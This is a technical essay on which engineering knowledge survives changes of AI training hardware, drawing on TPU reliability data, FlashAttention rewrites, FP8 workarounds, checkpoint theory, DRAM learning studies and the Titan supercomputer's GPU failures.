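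*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a later family of models, describes an automated version. The system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums (short numerical summaries of the data) from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700. It usually found the faulty chip within minutes, while on earlier large runs the search could take many hours, much like Meta's searches for numerical errors on its H100s.

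This method can only find errors that disturb the measurements enough to look suspicious. Ironwood adds two hardware checks. The first is a self-test engine inside the matrix unit, which runs test calculations in the factory, during burn-in and later in service. It can catch defective chips that passed the usual factory tests, as well as chips that developed a defect afterwards.

The second is a replay unit that checks for intermittent errors, which may occur only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain data patterns. The vector unit has parallel lanes that perform the same operation on different numbers. While a real job runs, the replay unit picks some operations at random and repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones. It uses instruction slots that would otherwise be idle, so it doesn't slow the job down.

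According to Jouppi and colleagues, the replay unit has consistently found defective chips that every other test missed. They don't report how many chips it found, or how much corruption still goes undetected. Model developers can ignore both features, but operators who knew v5p had new signals to interpret.

Operators also had to deal with larger power swings. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) shows that a large training job can change its power draw by megawatts within seconds or milliseconds. Google added hardware and software to smooth these swings.

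### Why was goodput 97% on v4 and 93% on v5p?

Jouppi and colleagues cite goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and 93% for Gemini 2.5 on v5p. They describe the Gemini 1.0 run as smaller than the Gemini 2.5 run, which used several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. Larger jobs stop more often, so the lower goodput does not mean that v5p was less reliable.

The two figures also measure different things. *Gemini* counts only time spent on useful new steps, while the *Gemini 2.5* figure of 93.4% is the share of time that the TPUs spent computing. About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks, and excluding them lowers the share to about 89% (0.934 × 0.955). Some of the rollbacks happened because engineers were debugging the model, so even the adjusted figure does not measure the machine alone.

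Google's recovery software seems to have improved even though the published goodput figure fell. For Gemini 1.0, Google raised goodput from 85% to 97% by keeping spare copies of the model's state in memory, so a job could recover without reading a checkpoint from storage. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Training continued on fewer groups of chips, at about 97% of normal speed, while the failed group recovered.

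Each of these changes took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the old method. Together they made up about half of the 6.6% of time when no computation was happening, or about two minutes an hour. If there were four interruptions an hour, ten-minute delays would have taken up 40 minutes of every hour.

### Did the stable design get models out sooner?

If tuned models are ready as soon as a new TPU appears, Google should have a shorter lag between a chip and the first frontier model trained on it. The one case with usable dates doesn't clearly show this. Jouppi and colleagues date v5p to 2023. *Gemini 2.5* says the Gemini 2 family was the first trained on v5p, and the earliest release it dates is an experimental model from December 2024. The lag was therefore at least 11 months, about the same as OpenAI's 10 to 12 months on the GB200.

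The comparison is loose, because Google may have trained other models on v5p earlier, and the lag may have more to do with chip supply or the timing of Google's research than with learning to use the hardware. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a stable design gets a frontier model out much faster. A stable design may instead save engineers work, but nobody has publicly measured that.

The failure data don't answer the question either. Zu and colleagues report rates only for v4, so we can't tell whether faults become more common when Google changes generation. Outsiders have no TPU equivalent of Delta's XID records.

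### A compiler fault at Anthropic

Depending on one compiler has a drawback, which Anthropic experienced as an outside customer. It runs its Claude models on TPUs as well as on Nvidia and Amazon chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One of these faults came from the XLA compiler and affected the serving of finished models, not training.

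A model writes text by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then choosing among the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The error occurred because the model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest.

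In late August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate XLA operation for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after this one and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

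Anthropic confirmed the problem on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It worked with Google's XLA engineers on the compiler and switched to an exact version of the operation. Its engineers had avoided the exact version because it used to be much slower, and they had not noticed until then that most of the difference had gone.

The incident had nothing to do with a new chip. A long-lived compiler preserves years of optimisation, but it can also preserve hidden bugs and workarounds whose full effect nobody remembers. Training jobs on TPUs also use XLA, although Anthropic reported no such fault in training.

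### Does the continuity hold for TPU 8t?

In April 2026, Google announced a training chip, TPU 8t, and an inference chip, TPU 8i. TPU 8t keeps the matrix units, SparseCores and 3D torus, though Gupta and Mugazambi call the two chips a "ground-up redesign". ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August, describes 8t's block diagram as very similar to earlier ones. JAX and PyTorch code that runs on Ironwood also runs on 8t. TPU 8i changed more, with a different network and a new unit in place of the SparseCores.

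Operators of 8t have more to learn than model developers. Google replaced the x86 host processors with its own Arm-based ones, and the SMMU slowdown on the GB200 showed that a move to Arm hosts can affect training speed. The chips can now reach storage without going through the host. A new network called Virgo connects the pods, which previously used Google's general data-centre network. Liquid now cools the optical parts as well as the chips. A pod fills 300 racks with 32 chips each, half as many chips per rack as on v4.

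Existing code may also need new tuning to run fast. TPU 8t reaches its top speed only with 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which runs at twice the 8-bit rate. The 8-bit rate is therefore about 6.3 quadrillion operations per second, 37% more than Ironwood's. But memory bandwidth fell by about 12%, from 7,380 to 6,528 gigabytes per second. As a result, 8t can do about 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic for each byte it reads from HBM, and some kernels that kept Ironwood's matrix units busy may be limited by memory bandwidth on 8t.

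The two-device arrangement may also change again. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes 8t as having a single compute die, but this needs confirmation because the article also lists four HBM stacks, while ServeTheHome reports six.

Google has not yet published reliability results for 8t. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a goodput target of more than 97%. 8t should reach it partly by routing around faulty links without interrupting the job, whereas v4 loaded its routing tables at the start of a job and kept them until the end.

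## Which knowledge survives a change of hardware, and which expires?

Knowledge of what a training job has to calculate and how it loses time has remained useful through several generations of GPU. Knowledge of a particular chip's instructions, settings and error codes often lasts only one generation. All four layers of know-how include both kinds of knowledge.

| Layer | Outlasted a change of hardware | Expired or became misleading |
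|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Power draw swings sharply when thousands of accelerators pause together | Switching off the GSP makes a GPU more reliable |
| Fault diagnosis | Swap two parts and see whether the fault moves | An alarm on XID 74 catches NVLink faults |
| Systems software | The rule for how often to save a checkpoint | Eight GPUs are the natural unit to schedule and replace |
| Performance tuning | Calculate attention in blocks that fit on the chip | FlashAttention-3's instructions for matrix multiplication |

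Everything in the last column depends on a part or a code that Nvidia later changed. The middle column depends on facts that remain true on a new GPU. For example, a synchronous job stops and starts as a whole, and on-chip memory is much faster than HBM.

### One attention kernel, rewritten for each GPU

The best-documented case is FlashAttention, a family of kernels for the attention operation. A text of N tokens has N² attention scores, one for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of stored values. A simple program writes the whole table of scores to HBM and reads it back, which is slow. The first FlashAttention, from 2022, instead processes the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory.

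Softmax needs the largest score in a row, to keep the numbers from overflowing, and the sum of all the exponentials. The kernel knows neither until it reaches the end of the row, so it keeps running values. Let m be the largest score so far, ℓ the sum and O the output. After a new block of scores s with stored values v, they become

m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(s − m′) v

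Dividing the final O by the final ℓ gives the exact answer. The next three versions kept this method, but each adapted it to a different GPU.

| Version | Paper | GPU | Best share of peak | Same code on the next GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 73% | about 35% on the H100 |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 75% | does not run on the B200 |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | 71% | – |

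The A100 multiplies matrices 16 times as fast as it does other arithmetic, so *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of the rescaling. It also spread long texts over more of the chip's SMs and divided the work within each SM so that groups of threads rarely had to exchange results. These changes made the kernel about twice as fast. On an H100, the same code performed up to 335 trillion operations per second, 46% more than on the A100, although the H100's peak is more than three times as high. Dao expected the H100's new instructions to make the kernel another 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

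The forecast proved accurate a year later, when *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported a kernel that was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast when calculating attention's output. The kernel uses two features of the H100. The chip's Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, can work in the background while the rest of the SM does something else, and a separate unit copies data. FlashAttention-3 has some threads only load data. Two other groups of threads take turns, so that one calculates exponentials while the Tensor Cores multiply matrices for the other. In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations per second.

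Those features made FlashAttention-3 fast but limited it to one hardware generation. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that Nvidia removed the H100's matrix instruction from the B200 and replaced it with one that writes its results to a new kind of on-chip memory. The slower FlashAttention-2 still ran on the B200 because it had never used the removed instruction.

### Twice the multiplication, the same exponentials

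Replacing the missing instruction would not have been enough. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the B200 doubled the rate of matrix multiplication in each SM but left the exponential unit unchanged. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, with attention heads 128 numbers wide, the two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ operations, and softmax needs 128² exponentials, which the unit calculates at 16 per clock cycle.

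| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per cycle in each SM | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Cycles for matrix multiplication | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Cycles for exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the H100, exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications and can run alongside them without adding time. On the B200, the two take equally long, so the exponentials delay the Tensor Cores unless the overlap is nearly perfect.

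FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates some of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It splits each one into two factors:

2^x = 2^⌊x⌋ × 2^(x − ⌊x⌋)

The first factor is a whole power of two, which the kernel gets by changing a few bits. A short polynomial approximates the second. The polynomial is less accurate than the hardware, but rounding the result to 16 bits hides nearly all of the difference. The kernel computes only 10–25% of the exponentials this way, because the method uses registers (the SM's smallest and fastest storage) that the kernel also needs elsewhere. Zadouri and colleagues also have the kernel skip rescaling O until the largest score has risen enough to change O by a factor of more than 256.

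The polynomial, one of FlashAttention-4's main techniques, may already be losing its value. The B300 and GB300 calculate exponentials twice as fast, which cuts the 1,024 cycles to 512. The GB300 was a small step from the GB200 for operators, but it removed much of the reason for people who write attention kernels to use the polynomial.

*GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) gives some further evidence that a direct port would have fallen short. In its simulation, FlashAttention-3 with its instructions replaced by ones that work on the B200 was still slower than FlashAttention-4. The evidence is weak because the researchers had no B200 to measure and could check the simulation only against published speeds for FlashAttention-4.

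Some of the tuning carried over. FlashAttention-4 still has two groups taking turns. It also starts the longest pieces of work first, so that SMs don't sit idle at the end while a few finish. Zadouri and colleagues took this ordering from general scheduling theory, and it made standard attention 4–8% faster on an H200, an older-generation chip. When PyTorch's engineers added the same ordering to their own kernel on a GB200, short texts ran up to 1.6 times as fast.

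Some people also carried over from one version of FlashAttention to the next. Tri Dao worked on all four versions, and Jay Shah worked on the third and fourth. Shah then worked on a new kernel for the B200, which was about two years old by then. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports that this kernel was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on that chip.

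A team can avoid these rewrites by using portable code, but the code runs slower. PyTorch's FlexAttention lets researchers describe a variant of attention in a few lines, and originally used the Triton compiler to produce the kernel. When FlexAttention came out, it ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper GPUs. That later fell to about 60% because FlashAttention-3's hand-written kernel improved faster. The difference was larger on the GB200, where switching from Triton to FlashAttention-4 made the forward pass of standard attention 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast.

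The next rewrite may take less work. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3, so an engineer or a program can try many more versions in a day.

### A workaround that moved into the chip

Knowledge can also expire when hardware takes over a job that software used to do, as has happened with number formats. Hopper GPUs calculate twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, but eight bits cover a small range, so a program usually stores a group of numbers with a shared scale factor.

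A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that Hopper's Tensor Cores keep only 14 bits of precision when they add FP8 products. In simplified terms, a 14-bit total between 8,192 and 16,384 can change only in steps of 1, so adding 0.3 has no effect. Over a long sum, such losses can make training unstable.

DeepSeek's engineers divided each sum into groups of 128 products. In symbols, with 8-bit numbers p and q and scale factors a and b for each group g, they calculated

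Σ_g a_g b_g (Σ_{i in g} p_i q_i)

The Tensor Cores calculated the inner sum. The kernel then copied it to the CUDA cores, the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, which multiplied it by the scale factors and added it to a 32-bit total. This kept the Tensor Cores from adding more than 128 products at low precision. It also let each group have its own scale factors, which had to be applied before the groups were added together because they differ between groups.

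The copying took extra time, and DeepSeek called the method a compromise. It asked chip makers for more precise addition and for Tensor Cores that apply the scale factors themselves. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats both requests. According to that paper, no open-source large model had used FP8 training before DeepSeek-V3, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. The method also seems to have been unusual. Among the earlier schemes listed in *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), the finest scaling used one factor per row.

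Blackwell's Tensor Cores accept numbers together with their scale factors in some low-precision formats, as *MpFA* (2026) describes. With those formats, partial sums no longer need to go to the CUDA cores for scaling. Nvidia had announced Blackwell nine months before DeepSeek published its request, so part of the workaround was already becoming obsolete before most engineers had read about it. Teams with Hopper GPUs still need the workaround.

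Built-in scaling doesn't by itself make the addition more precise. A team moving to Blackwell would have to test long FP8 sums before removing the 32-bit total. It would also have to learn how to supply scale factors to the new chip, because the requirements differ between formats. DeepSeek's approach of scaling in small groups and adding in higher precision remains good practice on either chip. So does testing FP8 on smaller models before using it for the final one, as DeepSeek did with models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

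### Why the checkpoint rule lasts

The rule for checkpoint intervals is older than GPU training. John Young published it in 1974 and John Daly later refined it, so engineers call it the Young–Daly rule. It follows from the earlier formula for lost time, where C is the pause to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the time between interruptions. Without restart time, which doesn't depend on T, the formula is

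L(T) = C/T + T/(2M)

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

Putting this back into the first formula gives a minimum loss of √(2C/M). A new machine changes C and M but not the formula. Every case in the table uses a 30-second pause.

| Job | Time between interruptions | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 7% |
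| Beam on 6,144 GB300s | 4.7 hours | 17 minutes | 6% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | 24% |

The rule also still works fairly well with old numbers. If the interval is k times the best one, the loss is (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum, so an interval twice as long as it should be raises the loss by only a quarter. Suppose a team uses the 14-minute interval from the H100 on a new machine that fails once an hour. It loses 15% of its time to pauses and repeated steps, compared with 13% if it had recalculated the interval. This is a smaller problem than an outdated attention kernel, which may not run at all.

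The rule assumes that interruptions arrive at a steady average rate and that each fault stops the whole job. Memory errors on A100s, however, came in bursts. And when Google trained Gemini 2.5, the remaining TPUs kept running while one group recovered, so a typical fault wasted much less than half an interval of the whole job's work. A change in how the training software recovers can therefore make the rule less relevant, even though a change of chip does not.

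### A model of partial transfer

The economists Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, built a model of someone who gets better at a technology by using it and has to decide when to switch to a better one. Every technology has a best setting θ, which the user doesn't know exactly. The user's uncertainty x is the variance of their belief about θ, and each use of the technology reduces it. The best setting for the next technology is

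θ′ = √α θ + ε

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the technologies are, and ε is the part that nobody can learn from the old one. The user's uncertainty about the first term is αx. If we set a novice's uncertainty at 1 for every technology, ε must have a variance of 1 − α, and uncertainty about the new machine is

x′ = αx + (1 − α)

Statisticians call 1/x the precision of a belief. An expert who has brought x down to 0.05 has a precision of 20, and a novice has a precision of 1. If each incident adds one unit of precision, the expert has learned from 19 incidents.

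| Similarity α | Expert's uncertainty on the new machine | Precision | Head start over a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 5.9 incidents |
| 0.3 | 0.715 | 1.4 | 0.4 incidents |

Even when the machines are very similar, an expert keeps less than a third of the 19-incident lead. More experience on the old machine would not help much, since even someone who knew it perfectly (x = 0) would have a head start of α/(1 − α), which is 9 incidents in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. An expert who skips a generation loses more, because the similarity across two steps is α², and with α at 0.9 the lead falls to 3.3 incidents.

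Nobody has measured α for training clusters, so these values are only illustrative, and a single value is unlikely to fit every case. α should be close to 1 for knowledge of checkpoint intervals, but it was close to 0 for knowledge of the H100's matrix instruction in the move to Blackwell. For operators, α must have been higher in the step from the GB200 to the GB300 than in the step from the H100 to the GB200. Because Google's TPU design is stable, α is probably higher for the people who write models than for those who run the cooling and networks.

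The model also leaves out the harm that old experience can do. Its expert always knows how much the machine has changed, so the expert's x′ is never higher than a novice's. In practice, an engineer who disables the GSP out of habit, or trusts an alarm for XID 74, may do worse on a new machine than a beginner who reads the current manual.

In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, a larger technological leap destroys more expertise, and users may not upgrade if they expect their productivity to drop temporarily. A company with a well-tuned H100 cluster had that reason to delay moving to the GB200.

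### What happens when generations get shorter?

After n incidents on the new machine, uncertainty is 1/(1/x′ + n), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. In the model, the loss from a wrong setting grows with the square of the error, so average uncertainty measures the average loss from not knowing the right setting. The table uses the expert from the first case, with α = 0.9.

| Incidents before the next machine arrives | Novice's average uncertainty | Expert's average uncertainty |
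|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the machine stays in use for 100 incidents, the two end up nearly equal, and the expert's head start saves about 0.02 per incident. If it stays for only 10, the head start saves about 0.20 per incident. When generations are shorter, a learner spends a larger share of each one near the starting level, so what they know on the first day matters more. The formula is the same whether that knowledge comes from an older machine, documentation or the manufacturer.

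Two things weaken the effect for a large company. First, learning depends on incidents rather than months, and a big cluster has incidents often. Beam's training job recovered from 103 interruptions in 22 days, so at that rate its engineers would have seen the first ten in about two days. Second, more frequent releases may bring smaller changes, which would raise α. But most of the 103 interruptions were probably common faults. A rare fault, such as the driver hang after 67 days of continuous running, may occur only a few times before the next generation arrives, so everyone stays close to the starting level on faults like that.

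### How much did memory-chip makers carry over?

Researchers have measured learning between generations in manufacturing. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied 32 makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. Within a generation, unit costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled, mostly because yields improved. As many as 90% of the chips could be defective early on, and with practice that figure could fall below 10%.

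Little of this learning carried over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow tested seven moves to a new chip, and experience with the previous chip made a meaningful difference in only two. Making one old chip taught a firm as much as making 0.36 of a new one in one case and 0.13 in the other. In the remaining five, the estimated effect was negligible or too uncertain to rely on. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market and five others left.

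Firms also learned from their competitors. In the two cases where experience with the previous generation helped, a firm learned roughly twice as much from each current-generation chip a rival made as from each previous-generation chip it had made itself. If training clusters are similar, an operator would gain more from other companies' records of the new machine than from its own records of the old one.

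The comparison has limits. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices using a model of competition. They also measured a firm's experience by what it had produced, which leaves out the knowledge of engineers a new entrant could hire after they had made the previous chip elsewhere. A chip maker learns to get more good chips out of a production process, while much of a training team's work, such as planning checkpoints or finding a slow server, stays much the same on a new machine. That is a reason to expect more transfer in training than in DRAM. But DRAM makers had three to five years with each product, and a training team has about one year before its machine stops being the newest.

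By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. The amount of experience that transfers thus seems to vary even between two kinds of memory chip, and neither result can replace a measurement on training clusters.

What a team can carry over to new hardware also depends on how it learned. In chip manufacturing, yields improved through deliberate work, not automatically with volume, according to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Some of what engineers learned was specific to the place where they had developed a process, and was lost when the process moved. Likewise, an incident on a training cluster adds to a team's knowledge only if someone works out what caused it. A team that just reboots the server may go through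 hundreds of incidents and still start the next hardware generation knowing little more than a novice.

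## What do experienced engineers bring to a fault that nobody has recorded?

A fault that appears in no log or manual can still have an ordinary physical cause. On any accelerator, hot chips slow down, metal corrodes, contacts work loose and solder cracks. An engineer who has seen these things happen can often guess the cause of a new symptom. The failures on the Titan supercomputer show how much this knowledge helps, and how long a diagnosis can take even with the manufacturers involved.

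The argument for experienced engineers is that a new accelerator generation changes the symptoms of a fault, such as the error code or the part of the job that stalls, but can't change the physics, so the list of possible causes stays fairly short. Someone who has worked through similar faults knows which causes are likely and which tests are quick, and needs fewer tests than someone who starts from the logs alone. For example, an engineer who had seen the power swings on Meta's H100s could have predicted them for Google's Ironwood before the chip existed.

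Physics limits the possible causes of an unrecorded fault, but engineers are least reliable at ranking those causes, because their sense of which are likely comes from earlier machines.

### Too much gold in Titan's connectors

Titan, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had one Nvidia K20X GPU in each of its 18,688 servers, slightly more GPUs than the cluster that trained Llama 3. In early 2013 it failed its acceptance tests because it completed only 92–93% of a 14-day series of stress tests and needed to complete 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*.

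Workers had noticed that communication between Titan's CPUs and GPUs was getting worse. Oak Ridge Today reported that the connectors between them had too much gold on their pins. The gold mixed with the solder and made it unstable, which led to cracks. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors, and by March technicians were resoldering hundreds of them each week.

Electronics makers had known for decades that gold can make solder brittle, but the team still needed several months of testing to narrow the problem down. In the logs, a cracked joint looks like any other communication fault, which could come from software, a cable or a chip. Knowing about gold and solder probably became useful only after the tests had pointed to the connectors.

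### Why did the GPUs start failing in 2015?

After the repair, Titan had one failure a week, compared with the one a day its operators had projected. As it entered its third year, its project director, Buddy Bland, said that early worries about running so many GPUs had proved unfounded, according to The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer*.

GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer began to rise in July 2015. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that double-bit memory errors ended 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. The staff did not grasp the size of the problem until April 2016. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day.

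One of the staff's rules made things worse. They left a GPU in service until it had had several double-bit errors, because a healthy GPU can have an occasional one. That was sensible in 2013, but by 2016 repeated double-bit errors meant that a GPU was dying, and it could ruin several jobs before anyone removed it.

An engineer who thought about causes could have found clues in the pattern of Titan's failures. They increased with age and were most common at the top of the cabinets, where the GPUs ran hottest. Wear accelerated by heat would produce this pattern, whereas stray particles flip bits at a fairly steady rate in old and new GPUs alike, and a software bug should affect every shelf of a cabinet about equally. In a later analysis of 19,319 GPUs, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 3,093 that failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 that fell off the bus, meaning that the server lost contact with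 them. For both kinds of failure, GPUs in the top section survived less well than those at the bottom.

By late 2016, Oak Ridge, Cray and Nvidia had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the GPU chip. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that a resistor on the card had no protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. An electric current was enough to trigger the failure, even when no program was using the GPU.

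Nothing in the logs identified the faulty resistor. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes double-bit errors and lost contact as the signature of this fault, but both symptoms have many other causes. Adamson, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2016*, call the diagnosis "a significant effort" and say an investigation of the failures led to the bad component. Somebody presumably had to examine failed cards, because no sensor monitored individual resistors.

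It isn't clear from these accounts who first suspected the part. Sulphur corrosion was already known, since manufacturers made resistors that resist it. Even so, three very experienced organisations took more than a year from the first rise in failures to find the cause. Titan is therefore evidence that old physics explains new faults, but not that experienced people will quickly see which physics applies.

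A later statistical study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and confirms that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study adds that failures also correlated with usage. Busy GPUs are hotter, so someone with only the usage records might have blamed heavy use and been partly right, but reducing the workload would not have prevented the failures.

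### Replacing half the machine

In December 2016, Oak Ridge began replacing the GPUs most likely to fail next, rather than waiting for them to fail. The new cards did not have the faulty part. Adamson and colleagues report that failures dropped in less than a month, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so Oak Ridge could not replace every GPU. Nvidia built a model that ranked the GPUs by age, location and exposure to heat. When failures peaked, the model predicted which GPUs would fail with over 90% accuracy. The partners found or manufactured enough cards to replace about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July.

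Large jobs kept failing more often than in the past. The staff had installed the new GPUs without considering the order in which the scheduler filled the machine, so a large job usually got a mixture of old and new. Zimmer and colleagues assumed one failure a day among the 9,500 new GPUs and five among the 9,188 old ones. A job with *a* new and *b* old GPUs then fails on average once every

24 / (a/9,500 + 5b/9,188) hours

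For a job on 4,000 GPUs, that is 57 hours if all are new, 18.5 if half are new and 11 if none are.

Knowing why the GPUs failed helped the engineers avoid a repair that would have caused more failures. They considered moving GPUs to group the new ones together, but rejected this partly because an old GPU in a hotter position would fail sooner. Instead, they reordered the scheduler's list so that large jobs got new GPUs first. In simulations, this and a related change gave those jobs 33% more hours on reliable GPUs.

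### The midday slowdown on Meta's cluster

Heat also caused the midday slowdown during Llama 3's training. On 16,384 GPUs, a 1–2% drop in throughput is equivalent to switching off 160 to 330 of them.

An engineer who knows how chips respond to heat would immediately suspect it as the cause of a daily cycle in training speed, but other users may also be crowding a shared network or storage system during working hours. Measurements can help tell the two apart. Heat lowers clock speeds, and its effect should be stronger on hot days, including weekends. Congestion does not change clock speeds but makes GPUs wait longer for data.

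Ordinary telemetry and a weather record are enough to tell them apart without visiting the machine. Physical knowledge was useful here, but it didn't need to come from a person.

### Heat was not the answer on Summit

Oak Ridge's next large machine, Summit, had 27,648 GPUs of a newer type. An engineer coming from Titan would have had good reason to expect double-bit errors where the GPUs were hottest. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) found no significant correlation between these errors and higher temperatures across Summit's GPUs in general, and linked them to high power consumption instead. Studies of the later A100 also found only a weak connection with temperature.

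The same physics applied to both machines, but their errors probably had different causes. On Titan, double-bit errors were often a symptom of a corroding resistor. An engineer who assumed from experience that double-bit errors come from heat would have started in the wrong place, whereas comparing errors with temperature, power and position would have worked well on both machines. George Ostrouchov's work on the studies of both machines is an example of how a method can remain useful when an earlier conclusion no longer applies.

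### Knowledge, access and contacts

Titan's engineers knew some relevant physics, could handle the failed cards and could call on Cray and Nvidia. People who argue for human engineers often treat these three advantages as one, but an AI agent with sensors, technicians and documents would be in a different position on each.

Textbooks and manufacturers' guides cover most of the physics, including sulphur corrosion, brittle solder and the effect of heat on clock speeds, and an agent can read all of them. But few companies publish what their engineers learned from experience, such as how often a suspected loose contact turned out to be a software bug, or which wrong explanation took up a month. Without such records, an agent may know every possible cause and still misjudge which are most likely. A person whose experience comes from a different kind of machine may make the same mistake.

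Physical access is harder to replace. An agent can ask a technician to swap two trays, photograph a connector or send a card to a laboratory, as remote engineers have to do. But both can miss things that nobody thought to ask about or measure. A leak sensor detects only the liquid that reaches it. A technician may smell hot plastic, hear a failing fan or feel a tray resist as it slides into the rack, and a remote engineer or agent learns of this only if the technician mentions it.

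Access also depends on having the authority to put hardware at risk. Opening a card may destroy it, and swapping parts may take a working rack out of service. A company may let a senior engineer order either step on a hunch but require more evidence from an agent. That limit is company policy, so it could change even if the agent did not improve.

Contacts at the manufacturer made the most visible difference on Titan. Nvidia supplied the model that predicted failures, and thousands of replacements were found for a card that was no longer made. No document could have provided either. Personal friendships weren't the only reason for this help, because Titan was one of the world's largest GPU systems and Nvidia had a strong reason to support it. An agent working for an equally important customer could use the same support channel if both companies allowed it, while an experienced engineer at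 a small cloud provider might wait weeks for an answer.

Nvidia publishes guidelines for diagnosing GPU errors, with sections on the first incident report and on finding which part of a server is at fault. Such guides are most useful for faults that Nvidia already understands. With a new fault, the person who can help may be an Nvidia engineer who has heard the same complaint from two other customers and will say so before the company confirms anything. An experienced customer may know whom to call. This informal exchange is probably the human advantage that an agent would find hardest to reproduce.

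### When a familiar answer ends the search

Experience can also do harm, which the partial-transfer model leaves out. One form of this is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins, people practised a long method for measuring water with jugs. Over 80% then missed a shorter method on problems where both worked. On a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long one.

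Luchins's participants were hardly experts, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested strong chess players. They showed 34 players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a five-move checkmate that every serious player learns and a less familiar solution that took three moves. Players who missed the shorter solution then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked.

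The last column of the table gives the predictions of 12 other strong players, who saw both solutions and estimated how many people would find the shorter one.

| Players | Number | Found the shorter solution | Found it once the familiar one was blocked | Predicted to find it at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | not needed | – |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
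| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% | 59% |

All of these players could find the three-move win, but many missed it while the familiar solution was available. Bilalić and colleagues compared them with weaker players who saw only the second position. By that measure, the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations below them.

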